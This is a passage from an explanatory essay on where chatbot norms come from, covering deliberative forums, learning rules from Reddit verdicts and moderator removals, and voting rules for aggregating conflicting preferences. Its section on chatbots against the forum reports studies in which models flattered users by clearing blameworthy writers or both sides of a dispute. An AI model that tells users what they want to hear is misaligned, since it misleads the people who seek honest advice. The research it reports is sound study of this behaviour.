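A group may converge because its members persuade one another or because some of them give in. Goyal and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using the 2023 forum and a larger one from 2022 on virtual worlds. If everyone merely drifts toward the average, the person who was most in favor at the start should still be most in favor at the end. The researchers therefore compared every pair of participants before and after, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

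τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Suppose four people start at 1, 3, 7 and 9. If each moves halfway toward the average of 5, they end at 3, 4, 6 and 7. All six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. If they instead end at 7, 3, 6 and 4, the final spread of opinion is the same, but four pairs have swapped and τ is −0.33.

In the 2023 forum, the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, and participants had the lower value on 41 of 44 questions. About 66% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69% for controls, who only answered the survey twice. Participants' opinions reshuffled more, but most of the reshuffling also occurred among controls, who had no discussion.

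Goyal and colleagues take the extra reshuffling as a sign that participants reconsidered their views. The reshuffling counts against a uniform drift toward the overall average, but it doesn't rule out conformity within rooms. If dissenters in one room give in to a supportive majority and dissenters in another give in to a skeptical one, many pairs of people from different rooms will swap places. Well-justified statements were associated with larger shifts, which is better evidence of persuasion.

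Deliberation did not always bring people closer together either. In the 2022 forum, the variance of opinion rose on 28 of 71 questions among participants but on only two among controls. In the 2023 forum, the controls' variance fell by a median of 5.8% just from answering again, compared with 9.3% for participants. An organizer without a control group could easily mistake that 5.8% drop for growing consensus.

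Dominant speakers are a related danger. The forums' software limits each turn to 45 seconds, which prevents long speeches, but it can't make everyone speak. At the 2021 event, an average of 28% of the people in a room said nothing about a given proposal, yet their opinions also tended to move in the direction of what others said. If confident or educated people speak more often, the final ratings may reflect their views more than their share of the sample suggests. An organizer could check this by comparing who spoke with whose opinions changed.

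### Who sets the agenda and who turns up

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum and had a commercial interest in the answers. Outside experts vetted the briefing materials, as they did for the 2025 industry forum. Vetting guards against one-sided arguments, although Hewitt and colleagues point out that no selection of material can be completely neutral. Balanced arguments also don't make up for missing questions. The 2023 agenda covered twelve questions, on topics including romance, offensive jokes and the use of personal data, but none about whether a chatbot should tell users they are wrong.

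The wording of a proposal can also favor one side. Participants rated whether chatbots should use emotional cues "to help direct the conversation and offer the greatest potential support". A chatbot could use the same cues to keep a lonely person talking, and support for the proposal as worded doesn't show that people would accept that use. Organizers could let participants add proposals, as Anthropic did in a Polis vote held without discussion, or have a critic of the company write half the proposals.

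The people who attend are unusual too. Only about 9% of those whom YouGov first surveyed took part in the 2023 forum. Of those invited, 39% completed it, compared with 74% of the controls, so even groups formed at random could end up different. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and describe them as generalizable to each country's population, but this weighting can't correct for an interest in AI. Almost 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot like ChatGPT. In the figure that Huang and colleagues cited, about the same share had heard of ChatGPT at all.

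Enríquez and colleagues note that deliberative events usually involve at most a few hundred people because they are expensive. Automated moderation has made larger events possible, and the 2022 forum had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. A larger event still leaves out the people who decline to attend. An organizer can estimate how they differ by asking everyone invited for their opinions in the first survey, then comparing those who attended with those who didn't.

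## Learning norms from how members of a community treat one another

Labelers, users and survey participants all answer questions that someone asks them. A developer can instead look at how people react when somebody breaks a rule, which ratings of a chatbot's replies don't show. For example, a user might skip a sister's birthday dinner, and the sister might stop answering messages. If she is punishing the user, her silence is evidence of a rule, and if an aunt calls to demand an explanation, her call is evidence that the rule holds in the wider family.

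How members of a community treat one another is more direct evidence of their norms than a rating is, because people may enforce their norms. Their conduct also shows where a rule applies. Most labelers would probably rate a comment that only thanks someone as polite, but moderators of some Reddit forums delete such comments as clutter.

Leibo and colleagues develop this idea in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They point out that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. Likewise, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit a customer-service one. They argue that people maintain these standards through sanctions, which are any responses that reward or punish conduct, from a smile to expulsion. If the theory is right, a developer who wants to know what is appropriate in a setting should find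 out what people there approve and disapprove of, because no general list of good behavior will contain the answer.

Developers can't observe most family quarrels. They can observe public forums, where praise and rebuke leave a written record.

### Verdicts and votes

The most heavily studied forum is r/AmITheAsshole, which had over 22 million subscribers when *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected its posts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains that members answer each story with one of five codes: the writer was wrong, the writer was not wrong, nobody was wrong, everybody was wrong, or the story needs more detail. Members also vote on the replies, and researchers often treat the top reply as the community's verdict.

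*Scruples* (2020) turned posts from late 2018 and early 2019 into a dataset of 32,766 stories with 626,714 judgments. Stories received an average of 19 judgments, but the median was only eight. If 60% of a community would blame the writer and eight members judge independently, there is only a 59% chance that most of them will blame the writer. There is a 23% chance that they will split evenly and a 17% chance that most will clear the writer. *Scruples* therefore reports how many people chose each verdict rather than only the most common one.

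A year later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi, a model that answered moral questions in a few words, on about 1.7 million judgments. Some of its material came from *Scruples* and other collections of forum stories, but crowdworkers supplied most of the judgments, so Delphi learned largely from a labeler pool judging a community's problems.

Disagreement gets more attention in newer work. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* gathered 22,451 dilemmas from the second half of 2024 and gave each a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. Training a model on only the top reply to each dilemma would treat a score of 0.55 the same as a score of 0.95.

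Even a unanimous verdict may leave the rule unclear. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes earlier research that found 47 topics in the forum's dilemmas, with most dilemmas combining more than one. If the forum blames someone for skipping a dinner without warning, the offense could be the absence, the lack of warning or both. The written replies often make the rule clear. One poster had found no trash bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging on a tree. The top reply explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home from parks without bins, a rule a model could apply to other parks.

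Forum members are also strangers to the people in the story. They judge the conduct but don't punish it by, for example, ignoring the writer's messages, so their verdicts are closer to opinions than to enforcement. Votes on replies do enforce rules, but these are the forum's own rules about how to judge. If members vote down every reply that excuses the missed dinner, a newcomer learns not to post such replies, regardless of how the writer's family responds.

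### Chatbots against the forum

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 4,000 of the forum's posts, half of which had a top reply blaming the writer. The models cleared those writers 42% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. GPT-4o praised the writer with the trash for intending to clean up. The researchers counted a reply as agreeing with the forum if it acknowledged any wrongdoing, so 42% is a conservative estimate. The team's later *Science* article reports 51%, but it used a different scoring rule and more models, so the increase does not show that chatbots got worse.

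Cheng and colleagues also report that their result held when they replaced the forum's judgments with those of online crowdworkers. This makes it less likely that the gap reflects tastes peculiar to Reddit users. It also suggests that hired people can side with the forum when they judge the conduct itself, even though they often reward agreement when they rate a chatbot's replies.

The models might still apply a more forgiving norm than either group. To test this in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) retold disputes from the other party's side, as Yang and colleagues did. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on both versions. A model with a consistent norm, however unusual, should normally blame one of the two parties. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs.

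| Model | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |

These models are now old, but the method is still useful because it separates flattery from an honest difference in norms better than a single verdict can, though not completely. The models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't wrong, so a model that would otherwise have blamed nobody had to clear both sides, which looked sycophantic. GPT-4o may also have written the second version so sympathetically that forum members would have forgiven its narrator too. The researchers assume that people would back only one side, but no forum members judged the retold versions.

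Replies can also contain more than a verdict. When the models could answer freely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered emotional validation to both narrators in 44% of pairs, nearly three times as often as it cleared both of blame. Someone who missed a dinner and is told "your feelings make sense" may take that to mean they did nothing wrong.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that exact rates of social sycophancy also depend on the user's language and on how people access a model. In a short student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering, agreed with both sides less often.

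People's replies can also serve as training data. *ELEPHANT* used pairs of model replies to posts from the forum and other advice requests, and marked as better the reply that matched the human one in validating or not validating the writer. Before this training, when the forum had blamed the writer, a small Llama model validated them 58 percentage points more often than human commenters did. Afterwards, it did so 3 points less often than the commenters. The same method failed to teach the model to question a user's framing of events. GPT-4o both labeled the training replies and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o counts as validation.

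### Unwritten rules in moderators' removals

Moderators are members, usually regulars, who can delete other people's comments. Their deletions show which rules a forum enforces on its members, including unwritten ones. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, tried to recover those rules from 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 Reddit forums removed between May 2016 and March 2017.

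The researchers saved every comment as it appeared and checked a day later which ones moderators had deleted. For each forum, they trained a classifier, a program that predicts whether that forum's moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran all 2.8 million comments through all 100 classifiers. This let them estimate, for example, whether a science forum's moderators would have removed a comment from a basketball forum, and group together forums whose classifiers made similar predictions. Software then sorted the comments that each group would remove into topics, and three people read ten examples from each topic and wrote down the rule they seemed to break.

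The researchers found 8 rules that nearly all the forums enforced, 21 that groups of forums shared and 15 that were specific to single forums. The widely shared rules include bans on personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse, and pornographic links. A group of heavily moderated forums, including r/science and r/AskHistorians, removes jokes and personal reactions. On r/AskReddit, moderators remove comments that cite Wikipedia, although no written rule forbids it. A labeler who judged such a comment without knowing its forum might well rate it higher for the citation.

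The narrower rules are less certain. The classifiers scored about 71% on a measure that combines missed removals and false alarms, so many of the predicted removals were probably wrong. The three readers could not identify a rule for 32 of the 100 topics, and they did not see the conversations around the comments. Some of their labels, such as "talking about guns", are subjects rather than rules. One comment they filed under "mansplaining" only distinguishes between a woman's goal and the effect of her actions, and moderators may have removed it for another reason.

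Removals also can't reveal a rule that everyone obeys. If nobody on a film forum ever gives away an ending, its moderators have no spoilers to delete, and the classifier will treat spoilers as acceptable. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call such rules passive norms.

A comment's survival also doesn't prove that a forum permits it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that Reddit moderators removed only one in twenty comments that broke widely shared rules in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. They were least likely to remove politically inflammatory comments and misogynistic or vulgar ones. Some moderators may tolerate these comments, and others may never see them.

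### Working out a rule from what follows a violation

A learner can use Bayesian inference to weigh such incomplete evidence. It starts with a probability that a rule is in force, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the rule explains each event.

Suppose a newcomer to a family gives a 0.5 probability to the rule "warn the host before missing a dinner". If the rule is in force, relatives punish a violation with probability 0.6, perhaps by complaining. If there is no such rule, someone still complains with probability 0.05, for some unrelated reason. After one punished violation, the newcomer's belief becomes

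(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.92

If nobody reacts, the probabilities of no punishment, 0.4 and 0.95, take the place of 0.6 and 0.05:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30

The punished violation changes belief in the rule more than the unpunished one does, because complaints are rare without a rule, while families often let a real offense pass. After one violation of each kind, in either order, the belief is 0.83.

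The result depends heavily on how often people enforce their rules. Suppose a forum's moderators remove one in twenty comments of a certain kind if a rule forbids them, and one in a hundred if no rule does. Seeing one such comment left up then lowers the learner's probability that the rule exists only from 0.50 to 0.49, and it takes 21 of them to lower it to 0.30. A learner that assumed the moderators were as vigilant as a family would wrongly conclude that the forum has hardly any rules.

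Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn this way, though only from compliance and violation. Their experiments contain no punishments, but they note that punishments would be further evidence that a norm exists. The agents gather apples. When an agent that wants apples walks past a tree on someone else's land, a property rule would explain why it acted against its own interest. An agent that isn't hungry gives no such evidence by walking past. The learner assumes that everyone else knows and follows the same rules, so it can pool its observations of the whole group.

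A learner considered 68 possible rules while watching three experienced agents that followed five. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. It struggled with a rule that farmers must pay the agents who clean the river. Farmers had to chase their cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the learner treated these failures as evidence against the rule. A human observer could make the same mistake about a relative who tried to call before the dinner but had no signal.

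The learner also accepted far too many rules. By the end, it had found 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of the rules it was confident about were real. For example, cleaners kept the river from ever becoming more than 55% polluted, so the learner never saw agents move when it was that dirty and wrongly concluded that they must not. A chatbot that learned from a community's conduct could likewise mistake the community's habits for duties.

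### What likes and early votes do to the record

The calculation treats each punishment as separate evidence. Suppose three relatives complain about the same missed dinner, and the newcomer starts with even odds that the rule exists. If each relative decided independently, each complaint multiplies the odds by 12, bringing them to 1,728 to 1. If two joined in only because the first had complained, the odds should be 12 to 1, the same as after a single complaint. People in a community constantly react to one another, so a developer who counts each reaction as separate evidence can easily become overconfident.

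Votes on forums influence later votes. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some comments on a social news site an artificial first vote. An upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the final score by 25% on average. Later voters largely canceled out artificial downvotes. On a site like this, a high score may reflect a chance early upvote as well as the comment's quality.

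Feedback also changes what people write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, but it can recur every day for years. Platforms increase or reduce this effect by deciding who sees a post, and ranking by engagement favors posts that provoke a reaction.

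Those data cannot show that the likes caused the change, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people in total. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a fictional network and then repeatedly chose which of two tweets to post. When most of the 12 expressed outrage, participants favored a tweet expressing outrage on their first choice by odds of about 5 to 1. When all 12 were neutral, they favored a neutral one by 1.7 to 1. In the first experiment, tweets expressing outrage then earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often over time. The researchers had given participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn to express outrage for approval, but not how many would do so without that incentive.

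Outrage can also look stronger than it is. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were about what they had just posted, and observers rated the writers as more outraged than the writers rated themselves. A model trained on such posts with observers' labels could learn to predict fury over a missed dinner when most people would be mildly annoyed.

The people who post are also a minority. *National Politics on Twitter* (Pew Research Center, 2019) found that, among American adults on Twitter, 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. A count of a forum's rebukes may therefore reflect the norms of a few members. The developer can count each person once per rule instead of once per rebuke. The developer can also hide the scores from a random set of voters and measure how much their votes differ from those of voters who see the scores. Neither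 step reveals the opinions of members who only read.

### Rules that people enforce but shouldn't

Even from a perfect record, the learner in the family example would learn what people punish but not whether they should. It would assign a probability close to 1 to a rule that was strictly enforced but unjust, such as racial segregation.

The research includes milder cases. One of the eight rules that nearly all of the Reddit forums enforced was against abusing or criticizing moderators. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call this rule problematic, and moderators have an obvious interest in it. By contrast, hostility toward Muslims and immigrants showed up as a violation in only one small group of forums. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan let agents with no initial rules learn from one another. The agents converged on shared rules, but many of these served no purpose, and the built-in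 penalty for breaking a rule probably helped them persist.

A defender of the theory of appropriateness can answer that the theory explains how standards persist, whether or not they are good. A chatbot also needs to know about unjust rules. If a woman's family expects her to ask her brother's permission to travel, a useful chatbot can tell her how her family may react without telling her that she ought to obey.

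Whether a developer can keep knowledge of a rule apart from obedience to it depends on the method. A model trained simply to avoid whatever moderators delete will follow their rules, good and bad. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two separate numbers. In simplified form, their agent subtracts from the value of an action

probability that the rule is in force × cost of breaking it

With a probability of 0.92 and a cost of 10, the penalty is 9.2. If the developer sets the cost to zero, the agent still expects others to follow the rule but has no built-in reason to do so itself.

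Someone has to judge how much harm a rule does, and records of how members treat one another are a poor guide. The people most harmed by a rule often keep quiet because they fear punishment, and moderators may delete the comments of those who speak up. A developer who wants their view of the rule has to ask them directly and keep their answers from the people who enforce it.

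## Combining judgments that conflict

If a developer asks both the people who enforce a rule and the people it harms, the two groups will often disagree. The developer then needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgments into one training signal or one list of principles. Different aggregation rules can produce different norms from the same judgments, so two companies could collect the same answers from the same people and still train chatbots that give different advice about the missed birthday dinner.

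### How training enlarges a majority

Suppose again that 60 of 100 people prefer a candid reply about the dinner to a reassuring one. During RLHF, developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as, which helps to keep its writing fluent. If training reaches its optimum, the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy gives the odds of a candid reply:

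new odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / b)

The strength of the penalty is b, and 1/b replaces β. A 60/40 split gives a score gap of ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of a candid reply by 1.5 to the power 1/b. If the starting model gives both replies equally often, b = 1 makes the chatbot candid 60% of the time, which matches the split in people's opinions. With b = 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the chatbot is candid 98% of the time.

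Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set b between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, an 80/20 split among people becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the chatbot's replies. Training may stop short of the optimum, but it pushes the replies toward that split.

Setting b to 1 would not reliably solve the problem, because the result also depends on the starting model. Suppose that model is candid 99% of the time and 60 of 100 people prefer reassurance. Training with b = 1 then lowers the share of candid replies only to 98.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this problem preference collapse and reports it in experiments with two small models. Removing the penalty doesn't help either, because the chatbot's best strategy is then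 to give the highest-scoring reply every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

Slocum and colleagues instead divide the penalty into one part that keeps the chatbot close to the starting model and another that controls how varied its replies are. In theory, the right setting makes the mix of replies match the split in people's judgments, apart from some remaining influence of the starting model. In practice, quality began to fall as variety increased, and the method worked best at settings between ordinary training and a proportional mix.

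Slocum and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels are one reason. They trained on Anthropic's early data, where much of the disagreement may be random. Favoring the other 60 people corrects mistakes if the 40 who chose reassurance were mostly careless, but it discards their view if they think differently about what family members owe one another.

With a proportional mix, two users with the same story could also get opposite verdicts by chance. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes another option from social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions. Some voting rules select several answers that together represent the voters, and a chatbot could list all of them in one reply.

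### When the majority's favorite loses

With three or more replies, the aggregation rule can change which one ranks first. Suppose reply A says plainly that the user was wrong, B asks what happened and suggests an apology, and C reassures the user. Of 100 people, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
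| A (candid) | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B (suggests an apology) | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C (reassuring) | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

Option A wins a majority vote against either of the other two. But a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs gives option B the highest score, because B has the highest average win rate.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's training data, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. The reward model must give each reply one score for all these circumstances. Given unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and complete freedom in choosing scores, it ranks replies by their average win rate. This ranking matches the Borda count, a voting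 rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the fitted scores rank replies in the same order as their average win rates. Fitting the model adjusts each reply's score until its predicted average win rate equals its real one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. The predictions for particular pairs can still be badly wrong. In the example, the fitted scores give B a 63% chance of beating A, although only 45 of 100 people prefer B. With even starting odds and b = 0.1, the trained chatbot would give reply B about 200 times as often as reply A.

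This may be a good outcome, since everyone ranks B first or second and 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favors broadly acceptable replies. Critics object that it can favor bland replies over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

A developer could reverse the result without meaning to by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, as many developers do. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many of these votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

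The choice of candidate replies also affects which one ranks first. Suppose the model that writes them produces nine nearly identical versions of A. Each version then has an average win rate of 0.51, and B's falls to 0.505, so A again comes first. Near-duplicates are common because language models often word the same answer in many ways.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 supporters of A pretended to like B least, A would win with 0.55, ahead of C with 0.50 and B with 0.45. Hired labelers have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

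No aggregation rule avoids every problem of this kind. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three alternatives. The Borda count puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and the ranked pairs method puts B first. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever alternative wins, most people prefer another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some such failure is inevitable. If a rule always turns people's rankings of three or more alternatives into a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and lets no single person dictate the result, then the collective order of A and B must sometimes depend on how people rank a third alternative. In the dinner example, A would beat B if C, the reassuring reply, were left out.

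### What a choice between two replies leaves out

A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how much the difference matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

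Suppose that 20 of 100 students gain 1 point of benefit from a reply that mentions the grant, and the other 80 gain 0.1 points from one that leaves it out. The average benefit per student is 0.20 points for the first reply and 0.08 for the second. But if every student always chooses the reply they prefer, 80 choose the second and 20 choose the first.

People who barely care about a choice may not choose consistently, which gives the minority more influence. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the score gap replaced by k times the difference in benefit. With k = 5, the students who mildly prefer to leave out the grant choose that reply 62% of the time, while those who need the grant choose the reply that mentions it 99% of the time. Each reply then wins half of all comparisons, although the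 one that mentions the grant is worth 2.5 times as much as the other. This happens because the students who need the grant care ten times as much, but their choices are only four times as far from a coin toss.

Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss distortion. It is the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit a training method achieves, in the worst case. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

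(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

For k = 5, this is about 2.5. Even with unlimited data, the best method may therefore achieve only 39% of the possible benefit.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons, instead of scoring replies. In the example with 23 people, that mix is 27% A, 64% B and 9% C. Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. When developers also penalize moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k, or without limit if they choose the comparison pairs in certain ways.

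These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit a typical chatbot loses. Nash learning also has no special protection for minorities. If 60% of people prefer one of two possible replies, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the chatbot gives that reply every time.

A developer could ask people how strongly they prefer a reply. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined such ratings in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. When several annotators agreed on the better reply, another annotator was more likely to agree with them if their ratings were stronger. The ratings therefore contain information, but the paper does not establish that the steps on the scale are equal. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) infers strength from how quickly people choose, on the theory that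 a strong preference leads to a fast decision, but labelers may also choose quickly because they are in a hurry.

Counting the strength of preferences gives more influence to people whose preferences are extreme. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to these people could be dangerous. For example, a user who is furious at any criticism could outweigh several who mildly prefer honesty.

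Changing the question may work better. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that comparisons do not let people separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. Many of the 80 students might choose to include the grant if asked what a chatbot should tell all applicants.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Another approach is to favor norms that different groups accept, as Anthropic did when it chose statements for its public constitution. For each opinion group, the voting website Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies these estimates together:

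group estimate = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added numbers give a group with no votes a neutral estimate of one half, and they hardly matter in large groups.

Suppose there are two opinion groups, one of 900 people and one of 100. In the large group, 90% approve of the statement "a chatbot should take its user's side", but only 20% of the small group do. In each group, 70% approve of "a chatbot should ask about the other person's side". The first statement has more support overall, 83% compared with 70%. But if the score is the product of the two groups' approval rates, the first statement scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the second scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

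The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the formula is meant to let even one small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly. It adds that scores can vary significantly with how the software divides people into groups. If the 170 people who reject the first statement were spread evenly across both groups, that statement would score 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69 and win.

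Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also favor uneven support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups, making up 70% and 30% of participants, and two statements, each with 60% approval overall. One statement has 60% approval in each group and scores 0.36. The other has 43% approval in the large group and 100% in the small group, and it scores 0.43 despite lacking majority support in the large group. Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so it would rank the evenly supported statement higher.

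Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division of the participants. They propose scoring a statement by dividing people according to whether they approve of each of the other statements, measuring the statement's support on both sides of each division, and averaging the results. In their tests on real votes, these scores were less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's.

Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts on X, does not use fixed groups. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe the original system, which predicts each rating as

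overall average + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system learns all these terms from past ratings. If only people with a certain viewpoint like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for their ratings and the note's general helpfulness stays low. X uses general helpfulness to decide whether to show a note. To compare this with Polis, suppose the large group has a viewpoint of +1 and the small group −1, and ignore leniency. A note that 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group find helpful then scores 0.55 from the terms other than viewpoint, and one that 70% of each group find helpful scores 0.70, regardless of the groups' sizes.

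In surveys of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people of different political affiliations rated notes chosen this way as more helpful than notes chosen by a supermajority vote. But a factual correction can appeal to both sides by citing a good source, while there may be no rule about family duty that both sides accept. The system also places every rater on a single scale. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still does this to avoid reading too much into limited data. If people are divided by both religion and party, one scale may not capture both divisions.

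### Other rules and their costs

Some conflicts arise only because the developer asks for one winner. If the developer instead asks which replies are acceptable, a majority may accept several. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues studied judgments by 20 people in Malaysia about which replies were acceptable. For 79% of 107 prompts, a majority supported more than one reply, though only three people judged each prompt, so two were enough for a majority.

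When people disagree about what is acceptable, a developer can try to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. Xu and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, which does this instead of maximizing the average. This can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose a group of 900 people rates one reply 9 and another 4, while a group of 100 rates them 3 and 4. Choosing the second reply raises the small group's rating by one point but lowers the overall average from 8.4 to 4.

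A reward model can also estimate how much opinions about a reply vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each reply, then judged each reply by the low end of its range. They used Anthropic's early data, in which labelers had judged some replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring by the low end reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. On contested questions, however, this method gives opponents something close to a veto, because a candid reply that 60 people love and 40 hate could lose to one that nobody minds.

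Developers could also refer contested questions to juries. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies. If 60% of people favor candor, a random jury of 11 will side with the other 40% about a quarter of the time, so minorities win some decisions by chance. But a group making up 10% of the population will have no members on 31% of juries. Reserving seats for such groups would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which groups get them.

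Finally, a chatbot can have separate defaults for different groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a way to train one chatbot for many overlapping groups and tested it with people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, which means it got about 93% of the benefit it would get from its own best fixed choice. Under Nash learning, the distortion was 1.28, or about 78% of that benefit.

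To use separate defaults, the chatbot must know which groups each user belongs to, which raises privacy questions. The gain can also be small. In the earlier example of older and younger people, separate defaults by age would give 60% of people the reply they prefer, compared with 50% for a single default. Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice does not affect anyone else. But if the user and the sister belonged to different groups, a chatbot with separate defaults might tell each that the other was to blame.

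Few of these methods have reached widely used chatbots. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that developers rarely use methods from social choice theory in RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several alternatives, including MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning, but describes some of the work connecting them to social choice as not yet settled practice.

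### The case for majority rule

RLHF does not strictly follow majority rule, so some of its problems are not arguments against majority rule. In the example with three replies, the trained chatbot hardly ever gives the reply that a majority prefers to each of the others.

Majority rule counts everyone equally, while rules that protect minorities give some people more influence than others. In the Polis example, 80 opponents in the small group can defeat a statement with 830 supporters. A simple vote between two replies also doesn't require the developer to draw group boundaries or measure how strongly people feel, which leaves fewer ways to steer the result.

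Coyne bases the choice of rule on the labelers' role. A majority vote suits labelers who stand in for the designers or answer factual questions, but it hides the spread of opinion in a community. For labelers with authority to decide, majority rule is the usual starting point. It can give the losing side a reason to accept the result, particularly when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some.

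That reason is weaker for a group that nearly always loses. If ten religious people in a hundred are outvoted on every question about family, grief and faith, they gain little from having an equal vote. A developer who keeps individual judgments can count how often each group loses and consider giving extra weight to groups that rarely win. Coyne thinks extra weight may be appropriate when labelers serve as evidence or have authority.

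A developer can also have the chatbot acknowledge the losing view in its reply. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding decision by majority vote but publish the dissenting opinions. A chatbot could likewise suggest that the user apologize to the sister and explain why some people would think an apology unnecessary.

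## Testing whether a different source changes the trained model

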